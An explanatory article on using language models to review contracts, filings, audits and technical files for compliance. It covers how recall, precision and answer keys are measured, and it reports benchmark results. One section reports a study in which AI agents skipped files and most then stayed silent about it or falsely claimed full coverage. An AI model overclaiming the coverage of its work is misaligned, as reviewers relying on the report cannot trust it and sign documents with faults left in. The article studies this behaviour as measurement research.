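# Language models as compliance reviewers and the risk of silently omitted findings

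## What is a compliance review, and what is a silently omitted finding?

In a compliance review, a reviewer checks a document, often a long one, against a set of requirements, such as a statute, a security standard or a client's contract policy. The reviewer reports every place where the document breaks a requirement, contradicts itself or lacks something it must contain. Lawyers, auditors and regulators' staff have long done this by hand. In recent years they have begun to give parts of it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because most of the work is reading, which models can do quickly.

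A compliance review produces a list of findings, and a trained reader can check each one against the page it cites to decide whether it is sound. If the review omits an issue, that reader has nothing to look up, and the document is signed or filed with the fault still in it. Mariyanayagam (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis*, states that the standard for information-security reviews is findings that are complete and defensible. Much of the worry about language models concerns defensibility, because a model can cite a clause that does not exist, but completeness is harder to check.

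### Where such reviews happen

Law firms call the last read of a deal document before signing "scrubbing". *ContractScrub*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) for this task, describes it as routine, painstaking work to find errors and inconsistencies in long agreements. Typical examples would be a term with two definitions or a cross-reference to a clause deleted in an earlier draft.

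Companies that want to sell shares to the American public file disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff reply with letters of numbered comments. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 380 of these review rounds from the public archive. The median round had 4 comments that could be scored, and about a tenth of the rounds had 21 or more. The paper's opening example is a company that attributes 40% revenue growth to strong demand and gives no detail on what drove it. The filing lacks an explanation that investors need, although nothing in the sentence is false. Other faults are contradictions. One passage in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) says that a rise in freight rates above 8% would squeeze operating margins, and the next sentence says those margins are structurally insulated from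 freight costs. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counted 187 errors in 50 real financial documents, or 3.7 per document, at an average length of about 4,700 words.

The evidence in a security audit is spread over many files. In a SOC 2 audit, an outside auditor examines how a service company protects its customers' data, and the longer version can involve hundreds of documents, according to *TrustBench* (Gurnaney, 2026). The auditor has to compare policies with system configurations, access logs and records of departed staff. If a former employee's account still works, that is a gap unless the register of approved exceptions explains it.

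The European Union's AI Act adds a newer kind of document, a technical file that the provider of a high-risk AI system must write before selling the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 11* text, which includes the 2026 amendments, the file must demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* text lists the minimum contents under nine headings, which include the system's intended purpose, the provenance of its training data, signed and dated test reports, and a plan for monitoring the system once it is on the market. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026. Marino, Hunter and colleagues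 (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, cite estimates that assessing one system can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500, and suggest that such costs may help explain the interest in using models for this work.

### Four ways to give the task to a model

The simplest kind is a **single-pass review**, in which one request gives the model the whole document and asks it to list every issue. It costs little, but it can return no valid findings even when the document has problems. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicting rules in the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. A single request found no inconsistency that survived validation, while a method that worked through small groups of linked rules did find some. In general, how much current models find varies a great deal with the model and the document.

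A second approach is to review retrieved passages. Software splits the documents into chunks, finds the few that best match a question, and shows the model only those. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, built such a system and tried it inside a Big Four accounting firm. The system searched 45 company PDFs to answer 240 control questions, such as whether the incident procedures assign roles to named staff. For each question, the model answered that the company complied, that it did not, or that there was no evidence either way.

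In an **itemised review**, the reviewer first lists what must be checked and then returns a verdict on each item. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this for clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A model listed the facts established by a consultation's transcript, then checked the note for each one. For a technical file under the AI Act, Annex IV supplies much of the list. The approaches can also be combined. The accounting-firm system is an itemised review because it uses 240 control questions, but it runs on retrieved passages.

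An agent is a model that can use tools to open files, search them and run commands, and that chooses what to read next. Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewing agents such tools. An agent suits a folder of documents better than a single request does, but it also determines how much of the folder is read at all.

### Issues, findings, recall and precision

Suppose a company that sells software for screening job applicants has written a 200-page technical file with 20 real issues. An **issue** is a place where the document breaks a requirement, contradicts itself or lacks something it must contain. For instance, the file gives the system's accuracy as 94% on page 31 but 91% in a table on page 142, the test reports are unsigned, and there is no monitoring plan.

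The company gives the file to a model, which returns 16 **findings**, a finding being an issue that a reviewer has reported. Fourteen of the 16 are real. The other two are **false alarms**: one of them, say, complains that the file never describes the user interface, which it does on page 12. Six real issues appear nowhere in the output, and these are the **missed findings**. Two ratios describe the result:

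- **Recall** is the share of real issues that the review reports: 14 / 20 = 70%.
- **Precision** is the share of reported findings that are real issues: 14 / 16 = 87.5%.

The company's compliance officer now checks the model's work by going through all 16 findings with the file open. She strikes out the two false alarms and confirms the other 14, so she knows the precision is exactly 87.5%. She still doesn't know the recall, because it also depends on the total number of real issues in the file, which is 20, and she can't find that number by checking only the reported findings, however carefully. The same list would have meant a recall of 93% if the file had contained 15 real issues, and 10% if it had contained 140. In every case, her check would have gone the same way and given the same reassuring precision.

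*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in answer keys and test suites that models write for grading other systems. A reviewer can read a wrong entry and challenge it, but to notice a missing entry, the reviewer has to come up with it, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

The number of issues in a real document is not known in advance, and even an official all-clear does not establish it. Zhang and colleagues had 93 records from the closing stage of SEC reviews but declined to use them as examples of clean filings, because a closed review does not establish that no deficiencies remain. Researchers therefore score a model against an **answer key**, a list of issues drawn up beforehand, which can be incomplete. Gurnaney's scoring treated every finding outside the key as a false alarm, but some were reasonable audit observations,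 such as an emergency change approved by direct message with no audit trail. The precision figures in that test are therefore too low by an unknown amount.

Both ratios also depend on what counts as one issue. In the SEC data, 3,012 comments break down into 6,099 separate requirements, and 62.7% of the comments contain more than one. A model that catches one of the two requirements in a comment has full recall if the comment counts as one issue, and half recall if each requirement does. In the technical file, each of the 20 issues counts once.

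### What makes a missed finding silent

A **silent omission** is a missed finding that the review's output gives no sign of. If the model had written that it could not open the scanned appendix on pages 170 to 200, any issues in those pages would still be missed findings, but the compliance officer would know to check them.

Agents often fail to disclose that they skipped files. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve different models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in whole. They compared each agent's final account with the record of what it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Agents admitted the gap in about a fifth of these incomplete reviews, did not mention it in 27.5%, and claimed to have covered everything in 52.8%.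 The test was lenient, since reading one line of a file counted as touching it. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed errors the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

Honest accounts of what the model read would solve only part of the problem, though. A model can read all 200 pages and still fail to connect the 94% on page 31 with the 91% on page 142. Its account of having read the whole file would then be true, but nothing in it would show that a finding had been missed.

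### Three meanings of "omission"

Researchers use the word "omission" for different things. Fox and colleagues use it for content missing from the document, such as a symptom that the patient reported but the note does not record. Chen and colleagues use it for an entry missing from the list that a model produces. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, speak of an "omission error" when a person fails to act because an automated aid gave no warning. This error is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid instead of checking for oneself.

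Missing content, a missed finding and a human error can all occur over a single fault. If the technical file has no monitoring plan, that is missing content, which is one kind of issue. If the model does not report the absence, that is a missed finding. If the compliance officer then sees nothing about monitoring in the list and signs the file, that is a human error. The three can also occur separately. The model may report the absent plan, so that there is missing content but no missed finding. It may overlook the two accuracy figures, which is a missed finding even though all the content is there. An officer who remembers the monitoring rule will catch the absent plan whether or not it is on the list.

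### Where a finding gets lost

Between the page and the report an issue has to survive four stages.

A reviewer needs an accurate copy of the text. Many files arrive as scans or PDFs, and converting them can scramble a table or drop a column. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents answered questions from an archive of scanned financial records, and several kept calling the document-reading service in a way that produced errors. Benchmarks can hide conversion problems. For example, He and colleagues corrected the structural faults in their converted tables by hand, so their models worked from cleaner text than a live review may offer.

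The right passage then has to reach the model. In a single-pass review it always does, at least nominally, but an agent has to open the right file and a retrieval system has to select the right chunk. With its smaller chunks, the accounting-firm system had a hit rate of about 22%, compared with an actual rate of 80% according to Roman and colleagues. They inferred the hit rate from how often the model answered that it had no evidence, without checking the retrieved passages, so it probably reflects both failed searches and failed reading. Contradictions are especially easy to miss at this step because the model needs two passages at once. In the study of conflicting rules, the methods that worked section by section validated only one inconsistency each, and in each case the conflicting statements were in the same section.

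When content is missing, there is no passage to retrieve. A search for the monitoring plan returns nothing useful whether the plan does not exist or the search failed. Roman and colleagues found that many real breaches had been labelled "no evidence", so in their final system they counted every such answer as a breach. Recall rose, but this rule causes a false alarm whenever the evidence was there and the system failed to find or use it, which happened often with one of their methods of splitting the text.

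Once the model has the passage in front of it, it has to recognise the issue and then include it in the report. Models sometimes fail at this last step. In only 30 of the 1,269 failed attempts in *TreasuryQA Bench*, the agent's own check had pointed to the right answer, but the agent reported the printed figure anyway. A cap on the length of the report can cause more omissions. Two of the systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a test of automated reviewers of scientific papers, gave only their 5 to 10 highest-priority comments. On the technical file, a limit of ten would hold recall to 50% even if the model had recognised all 20 issues.

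The losses multiply. Here is one way, with invented rates, in which the 20 issues in the technical file could have become 14:

| Stage | Issues that reach it | Issues that survive it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read in correctly | 20 | 19 | 95.0% |
| Passage reaches the model | 19 | 17 | 89.5% |
| Issue recognised | 17 | 15 | 88.2% |
| Issue kept in the report | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

Recall is the product of the rates in the last column, 0.950 × 0.895 × 0.882 × 0.933 ≈ 0.70. Each stage loses at most 12% of the issues that reach it, but together the stages lose about 30%. If the model recognised every issue put in front of it and nothing else changed, 17 issues would reach the last stage, about 16 would reach the report, and recall would rise only to 79%. The rates can be multiplied only because each one is measured on the issues that survived the previous stage. Multiplying rates measured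 separately on different documents may give the wrong recall, since an issue in a badly scanned table is likely to be hard both to read in and to recognise.

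## How is recall measured on documents whose issues are known?

To measure recall, researchers have to decide where the answer key comes from, when a finding matches an entry in it, and how to average the results. Those decisions can change the score by tens of percentage points, so a recall figure means little unless researchers report them too.

### Where answer keys come from

The surest way to know what is wrong with a document is to plant the error yourself. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FIND by having financial experts plant one inconsistency in each document, such as a table total that no longer equals the sum of its rows. Creating, annotating and reviewing each one took two hours on average. Models can plant errors with far less human work. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, one model wrote errors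 into 74 scientific papers and a second model removed the edits that looked like typos or contradicted nothing, which left 3,365 planted errors.

Planted errors are limited to those that people and models can think of. FIND's annotators put most of theirs in the first half of the document. The model that altered the scientific papers tended to change long equations rather than short ones, and the filter kept an error only if there was concrete evidence against it, which probably removed some of the subtler ones. The study warns that the same kinds of mistake may be salient both to the models planting errors and to the models looking for them, which would inflate recall. Some of the planted errors were also defective. One author checked 40 and found that 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors at all. One edit produced the expression "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶", which is stranger than most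 real mistakes. Such defects can lower recall, because even a perfect reviewer has no reason to report a planted change that isn't an error.

Skill at finding planted errors may not carry over to other issues. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a Japanese legal model trained on examples made by inserting one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, into 322 sound contract clauses. Learning to spot these terms did not transfer to checklists drawn from official commentary, which stressed consequences particular to start-ups, such as a clause's effect on a later stock-market listing.

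Experts can instead annotate real documents. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) uses a well-known collection of contracts in which experts have marked the relevant passages. The resulting answer key has a realistic mix of issues, but it can include only what the experts noticed, and experts disagree. When Lovering's financial experts judged whether a model's findings were real, two graders gave the same verdict on only 58.8% of them before discussion. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked a set of popular benchmarks, none of them about compliance review, and found that on most of them the majority of apparent model errors came from wrong labels or bad questions.

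A third source is errors that authors have later corrected. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 scientific papers with 91 errors, keeping an error only if the paper's own authors had acknowledged it. These errors are real and mattered to someone, but somebody had to find each of them, so the answer key cannot include the hardest errors, which nobody has spotted. The mix of errors also depends on what people look for. The early collection had so many duplicated images that Son and colleagues removed some of them. One of their two sources was PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, and its users may be good at spotting copied images.

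Measured recall depends heavily on the answer key. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies in FIND but only 12 of 25 that authors had corrected in their own papers, and the best models found 7 to 11% of those that analysts had identified in published financial reports. Planting alone does not explain the gap, because the errors in the financial reports mostly involved sums over long tables, and a reviewer had to combine about 19 pieces of evidence to detect one, compared with 5 in FIND.

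### Deciding whether a finding matches the key

Suppose the key for the 200-page technical file lists an inconsistency between the accuracy given on page 31 (94%) and on page 142 (91%), and the model's output is "the accuracy claim on page 31 is poorly supported". The matching rule determines whether this counts as finding the issue.

A rule based on text spans compares the passages that the model quotes with those in the key. It is fast and repeatable, but it penalises a model that quotes a slightly different sentence. A keyword rule checks for particular words. In Gurnaney's test of security audits, each planted gap had a list of keywords and a minimum number that had to appear in the report. Such a rule can reject a correct finding that is worded differently or accept a wrong one that contains the keywords. The third option is to have another model judge whether the finding and the key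 entry describe the same issue.

Lovering and colleagues scored the same GPT-5 outputs in three ways. The outputs got 33 out of 100 for overlap with the experts' text spans, 45 for similarity to the experts' descriptions, and 64 from a model grader. Only the last is a recall figure, since the other two give partial credit. The model grader agreed almost perfectly with human graders, with a kappa of 0.96 on 200 responses. The three methods mostly ranked the eleven models similarly, but there were exceptions. Among the open models, for example, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than gemma-3-12b on text spans (13 to 7) but lower with the model grader (6 to 20).

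Model graders have also done well at the related task of detecting what a text leaves out. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2026) found that simply asking a model what was missing worked surprisingly well compared with methods that first broke the text into separate facts or questions, although it was less robust and its results were harder to interpret.

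Many benchmarks combine the rules. In the test on scientific papers, a comment first had to quote roughly the right passage. A model then rated from 1 to 5 whether its explanation identified the planted error, and a rating of 3 was enough to pass. On a sample of 58 errors, recall was 47% (27 errors) when a 50% overlap with the passage was enough, and 40% (23 errors) when the overlap had to be complete. This small drop suggests that the model's rating mostly determined which errors counted as found.

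Progress can be hard to measure when the grader changes. The best model in the original SPOT test, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1%. A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reported 55.2% for a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.7% for a system built around the same model. These two figures can be fairly compared with each other, because the papers and the grader were the same, but not with o3's 21.1%. Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and they say their figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. They also tested only 29 errors in equations and proofs, a category in which o3 had done much better than it did overall. Newer models are surely better at finding errors, but the two studies can't show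 by how much.

In the technical file example, the rule for accepting a finding can change the scores even though the model's output stays the same. The model returned 16 findings, of which 14 matched the file's 20 known issues, so its recall was 70% and its precision 87.5%. Suppose a strict rule requires every relevant page number, and three of the 14 real findings cite only one page of two. Recall falls to 11/20 = 55%, and precision falls to 11/16 = 69%, because each rejected finding counts as both a missed issue and a false alarm. If a loose rule instead accepts any complaint about the right page, and one of the two false alarms falls on a page with an issue the model missed, recall rises to 75% and precision to 94%.

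### What an incomplete key does to the score

Even a perfect matching rule cannot correct for issues missing from the key. Suppose the experts who wrote the key for the technical file found only 15 of its 20 issues. The model found 12 of those 15, plus 2 of the 5 they missed, and raised 2 false alarms.

| | Against the 15 known issues | Against all 20 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Real issues reported | 12 | 14 |
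| Missed findings | 3 | 6 |
| False alarms | 4 | 2 |
| Recall | 12/15 = 80% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Precision | 12/16 = 75% | 14/16 = 87.5% |

The two real issues that only the model found are counted as false alarms, which makes its measured precision too low. Three other issues that neither the experts nor the model noticed are not counted as missed, so its measured recall is too high.

The error in precision is always in that direction, as long as the entries in the key are sound. The error in recall depends on whether the unknown issues are harder for the model than the known ones. Here the model found 80% of the known issues and 40% of the others, so the key overstated its recall. If it had found 80% of both, the incomplete key would have given the correct recall. If it were better than the experts at some kind of issue, the key would have understated its recall. For compliance reviews, the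 key seems more likely to overstate recall, because an issue that is hard for an expert to see will often be hard for a model too. But that is a guess about each kind of issue, and it can't be checked using the key alone.

Answer keys often omit enough real errors to distort measured precision. Lovering and colleagues had people grade the GPT-5 findings that matched no planted inconsistency, and on average 52.5% of them were real faults in the original documents. A rule that counted everything outside the key as wrong would have treated these real faults as false alarms. Son and colleagues used that rule for SPOT, and o3's precision came out at 6.1%. They justify it by saying that genuine extra errors looked very unlikely in their case studies. That may have been true of the models they tested in 2025, but 76 of their 83 papers have exactly one error in the key, and it is hard to believe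 that so many scientific papers contain only one error each. The 6.1% is therefore best read as a lower bound. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* gives no precision figure for its planted errors because, without expert annotation, nobody could tell a false alarm from a fault already in the paper.

### Which average?

Say that the 20 issues in the technical file are of three kinds:

| Kind of issue | In the file | Found | Recall |
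|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Broken requirements | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Missing content | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Recall averaged over issues is 14/20 = 70%. The **macro average**, which weights each category's recall equally, is 59%. It prevents a model from scoring high overall by finding one common, easy kind of issue, but it also gives a lot of influence to categories with few examples.

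Pooling all errors can rank systems differently from averaging across categories. In the test on scientific papers, a commercial system called Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the planted errors and an open system called 'coarse found 20.7%. Averaging the study's four category scores for each system instead puts 'coarse ahead, by about 25% to 23%. The reversal comes entirely from reasoning errors, of which 'coarse caught 40% and Reviewer3 caught 10%. Only 221 of the 3,365 errors in the full benchmark are reasoning errors, so the macro average here rests on rather little data.

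Neither average reflects how serious each issue is. Severity-weighted recall does, by giving serious issues more weight. If four of the 20 issues in the technical file are serious and count five times as much as the others, a model that finds two of those four and 12 of the 16 minor ones has a weighted recall of (2 × 5 + 12) / (4 × 5 + 16) = 22/36 = 61%. This is probably the most useful of the three numbers for someone about to sign the file, but somebody has to choose the weights. Son and colleagues used what happened to each paper as a rough guide to severity. Of the errors in their dataset, 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

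### The chance of finding everything

A compliance officer may care less about average recall than about whether the list of issues is complete. If a model finds each issue with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* issues in a document with probability *pⁿ*.

| Recall per issue | All 4 issues found | All 20 issues found |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 66% | 12% |
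| 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 94% |

A reviewer with 90% recall finds every issue in a document with 20 issues only about one time in eight. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, it needs a recall per issue of about 99.7% (the twentieth root of 0.95).

Real misses are not independent, so a model may produce complete lists more or less often than the formula predicts. Complete lists can be more common when some documents are easier than others. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* points out that a reviewer who catches one error in a paper is more likely to catch the others, because the errors share a subject and a style of writing. If a model finds all 20 issues in half of its documents and 80% of them in the other half, its average recall is still 90%, but it produces a complete list about 51% of the time, compared with 12% if misses were independent. Complete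 lists can be rarer when some issues within a document are harder to find than others. A model that always finds the same 18 of 20 issues and never recognises the other two also has a recall of 90%, but its list is never complete. The formula is therefore only a guide, and a benchmark with several issues per document should report directly how often the model found them all. FIND has only one planted inconsistency per document, so it cannot measure this.

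### Why recall needs a false alarm rate beside it

Recall should be reported alongside the number of wrong findings, because a reviewer that flagged every sentence in a file would have perfect recall but be useless. For an open-ended list, the natural measure is the share of findings that are false alarms, which is one minus precision. In an itemised review, researchers can also count how many compliant items the model wrongly marked as breaches.

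Gurnaney's results show why recall alone is not enough. Three models had similar average recall, at 94% for Claude Opus 4.7, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but their precision was 47%, 63% and 39%. Haiku reported 14.6 findings per task, twice as many as Sonnet, and had slightly lower recall. All three precision figures are too low because that answer key has gaps, but someone still has to read the longer lists.

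Longer lists of findings also have more chances to match the answer key by luck. A benchmark that checks every finding against each entry in the key and keeps the best match will favour a model that reports more, and a loose matching rule makes this worse.

### Why two runs on the same document differ

A model that reviews the same file twice will usually produce two different lists of findings. It writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice. A small early difference, such as which table it checks first, affects everything that follows. Jayaram and colleagues add that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning about a long document. Separate runs may focus on the same sections and leave others barely checked.

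Son and colleagues ran each model eight times on every paper. A single run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors on average, and four runs together found 37.8%. If each run had an 18.4% chance of catching any given error, four runs would have found about 56% (1 − 0.816⁴). The shortfall means that some errors were much easier for o3 to find than others, and that it would almost never find many of them, however many times it was run. These models are old and their recall figures are out of date, but any test that runs each task only once still can't show how much its results vary between runs. Gurnaney's test ran each task once, so the two-point difference in recall between Opus and Sonnet may be due to chance.

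Current models vary from run to run, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model got credit for a family only if it was consistently right across repeated tries and all four versions, the same five averaged 85.8%. The weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison fell to 18.6%.

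These were short questions, many of them about pictures, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about contracts or technical files, but the distinction still applies to them. If a model catches an issue in three runs out of four, its average recall on that issue is 75%, but a company that runs the review once has a one-in-four chance of missing it. A benchmark can separate the issues that a model finds every time from those it finds only sometimes if it runs each document more than once and reports both figures.

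## What share of the issues do current models find?

When researchers plant errors in documents and ask models to find them, the best models of 2026 report between about half and nine-tenths of the errors. Recall depends at least as much on the test as on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was evaluated on four of the tests below, and its recall ranged from 51% to 82%. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so the best recall today is probably somewhat higher, although a newer model does not always find more.

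### Chinese national standards

*Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on Chinese national standards, the documents that set technical requirements for products and services. A standard must itself follow drafting rules. It must stay within its declared scope, use its defined terms consistently, and choose between "shall", "should" and "may" according to how binding each clause is. The researchers planted 7,306 breaches of such rules in 488 standards, about 15 in each. Each model received a complete standard and had to report every error, assigning each to one of 25 fixed types.

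GPT-5.6 Sol found 52% of the errors, GPT-5.5 found 51%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found 50%. The best open-source model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, found 40%. In an average standard, the best model reported about eight errors and missed seven. The human reviewers, two experts and three trained graduate students, found 83%. At that rate, they would miss two or three errors in an average standard.

A finding counted only if it had the right location, the right one of five broad categories and the right error type, so the models may have noticed many more errors than their scores show. This strict rule may have lowered the human reviewers' scores less, if they knew the classification well.

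### Financial reports and other long documents

For the FIND benchmark, financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 500 documents, 375 of which are in the test set. The documents are labour statistics reports, credit analyses of new bonds, quarterly company filings, municipal bond disclosures and non-fiction books, and their median length is about 60 pages. The model has to list every inconsistency it can find, and it gets credit if the list includes the planted one.

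Kensho, the AI company that built the benchmark, has since tested newer models. Its *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found 76% of the issues, up from 64% for GPT-5.

| Documents | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 87% | 92% |
| Credit analyses of new bonds | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 73% | 84% |
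| Municipal bond disclosures | 43% | 60% |
| Non-fiction books | 52% | 63% |
| Average | 64% | 76% |

The share of missed inconsistencies fell by a third between the two models, from 36% to 24%. Smaller models improved too. GPT-5.4 mini found 67%, slightly more than the full-sized GPT-5. But GPT-5.5 still missed about 40% of the inconsistencies in bond disclosures and books, the longest documents in the set.

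Besides the planted inconsistencies, GPT-5 found about one real error per document that the authors had missed. It reported 196 findings on 50 research papers, and two members of Lovering and colleagues' own team judged 136 of them (69%) to be real, or nearly three per paper. None of the errors changed a paper's conclusions, and some papers were not meant to be final versions. The team also ran models on a late draft of its own paper and found five inconsistencies.

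### Contracts

For *ContractScrub*, the benchmark for the last read of a contract before signing, experienced lawyers wrote contracts with nine kinds of errors. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model trained for legal work, describes the test as 44 contracts, with each request asking for one specified kind of error. That should make the task easier than an open-ended search.

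The abstract of *ContractScrub* exists in two versions with different top scores. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *ContractScrub* reports that only one model scores above 0.60 in macro-average recall. In the version posted on 20 August 2026, only one model reaches 0.75. The wording is otherwise almost identical, and neither version explains the change. The most likely explanation is newer models, since authors submit conference papers months before the conference, but a corrected answer key or a different scoring rule could have the same effect. The later figure is the better one to use for current models. At that score, the best model still misses about a quarter of the errors in an average category.

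Recall is lower when the answer key calls for legal advice as well as proofreading. On the checklists that *XLaw-JP-27B* drew from official commentary on Japanese model contracts, Claude Opus raised 47.5% of the points, while every open model tested raised between 17% and 27%. The held-out half of the contracts has only 93 review items, so the figures are rough, but the gap between Opus and the open models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

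Lawyers also review contracts to find out which clauses they contain. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models roughly 40 questions about each of 102 commercial contracts, such as whether either party's liability is uncapped. The contracts and expert answers come from CUAD, a public collection. A model had to quote the relevant passage or reply "no related clause", which was the right reply to about 70% of the questions. A wrong "no related clause" is a silent omission because it looks the same as the many correct ones.

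The 19 models in this test date from the middle of 2025, so their scores are well out of date. They are still useful for showing how a false denial relates to other kinds of miss:

| Model | Existing clauses wrongly denied | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 69% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 62% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 30.6% | 35% | 73% |
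| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 31% | 13% |

The recall and precision columns follow from the F1 and F2 scores that Liu and colleagues published. Both scores combine precision *P* and recall *R*, but F2 gives recall more weight. Since 2/F1 = 1/*P* + 1/*R* and 5/F2 = 1/*P* + 4/*R*, subtracting the first equation from the second gives *R* = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1). For GPT-4.1, *R* = 3 / (5/0.672 − 2/0.641) ≈ 0.69.

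GPT-4.1 therefore missed about 31% of the clauses but denied the existence of only 7%. In its other misses, it quoted text that was incomplete or came from the wrong place, and the benchmark gives credit only for the whole passage. An incomplete quotation may still lead a lawyer to the right page. About 12 questions per contract have a relevant clause, so GPT-4.1 made a little under one false denial per contract, and the compressed Qwen model made nearly four.

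A model can also avoid false denials by almost never answering "no related clause". Gemma 3 4B never made a false denial, but its precision of 13% suggests it quoted something almost regardless of what the contract contained.

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, a second study of the same contracts, measured this opposite error, returning text when no clause exists. It tested a version of RoBERTa, a small language model of a much older generation, with thresholds set to aim for 90% recall. The model recovered 82.2% of the passages that experts had marked, but it also returned text for 45.4% of the questions whose correct answer was "none".

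One category in that study shows how a system can look accurate by reporting nothing. Some contracts have an escrow clause, which requires the supplier to deposit its source code with a third party. The researcher had no examples of these clauses to set a threshold with, so the system returned nothing for any of the 102 contracts. Its false alarm rate was therefore 0%, but it missed all five passages in the only contract that had an escrow clause.

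### Security audits and internal policies

Recall is highest on *TrustBench*, the test of security audits. Each of its 20 tasks has one to eight invented documents and a single control to assess, such as whether the company removes access when staff leave. The three Claude models each found at least 90% of the planted gaps, while GPT-5.5 found 82%, GPT-4.1 71% and GPT-4o 55%. Gurnaney concludes that recall is easy for current models and that they differ in precision.

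That conclusion fits these tasks better than audits in general, because the model was given documents already matched to each control. In a real audit, someone has to do that matching.

Results from a larger collection of real policies are less encouraging. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts in one police department's policy library of about 84 documents. The complete system found 16 of 26 known conflicts, or 61.5%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 43% to 78%.

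The study attributes the shortfall to the whole processing pipeline and does not treat it as a measure of what the models can do. In one step, Claude Haiku condenses the policies into separate provisions, and any requirement lost there cannot be compared later. Haiku also helped select the candidate conflicts for the benchmark. If it tends to overlook certain conflicts, they may be missing from both the system's output and the answer key, which would make the 61.5% too high.

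### Why one model scores so differently on different tests

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in scientific papers and used a model to judge whether each system's comments identified them. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any single model.

| Test | What the model reviews | GPT-5.5 | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnaney | One to eight short audit documents | 82% | 94% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
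| Kensho | Professional documents, median 60 pages | 76% | 76% (GPT-5.5) |
| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | Scientific papers | 71% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| Wang and colleagues | Chinese national standards | 51% | 52% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The audit tasks are short and tell the model which control to assess. The national standards contain about 15 errors each, under rules that most people have never read, and the model has to classify every error correctly. These differences make the 31-point gap in scores unsurprising, and none of the scores alone would predict recall on a technical file under the AI Act, for example. Reviewing a company's 200-page file with several kinds of issue is probably more like the tasks in the lower half of the table.

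The ranking of models changes between tests too. GPT-5.5 came first on the scientific papers but behind Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and cheaper model, on the security audits. Newer versions sometimes do worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 of the 100 errors in the scientific papers, while the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 caught 59 and 60. A gap of that size could be due to chance, but Opus 4.8 also did badly on the national standards, where it found 29% of the errors, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4 mini.

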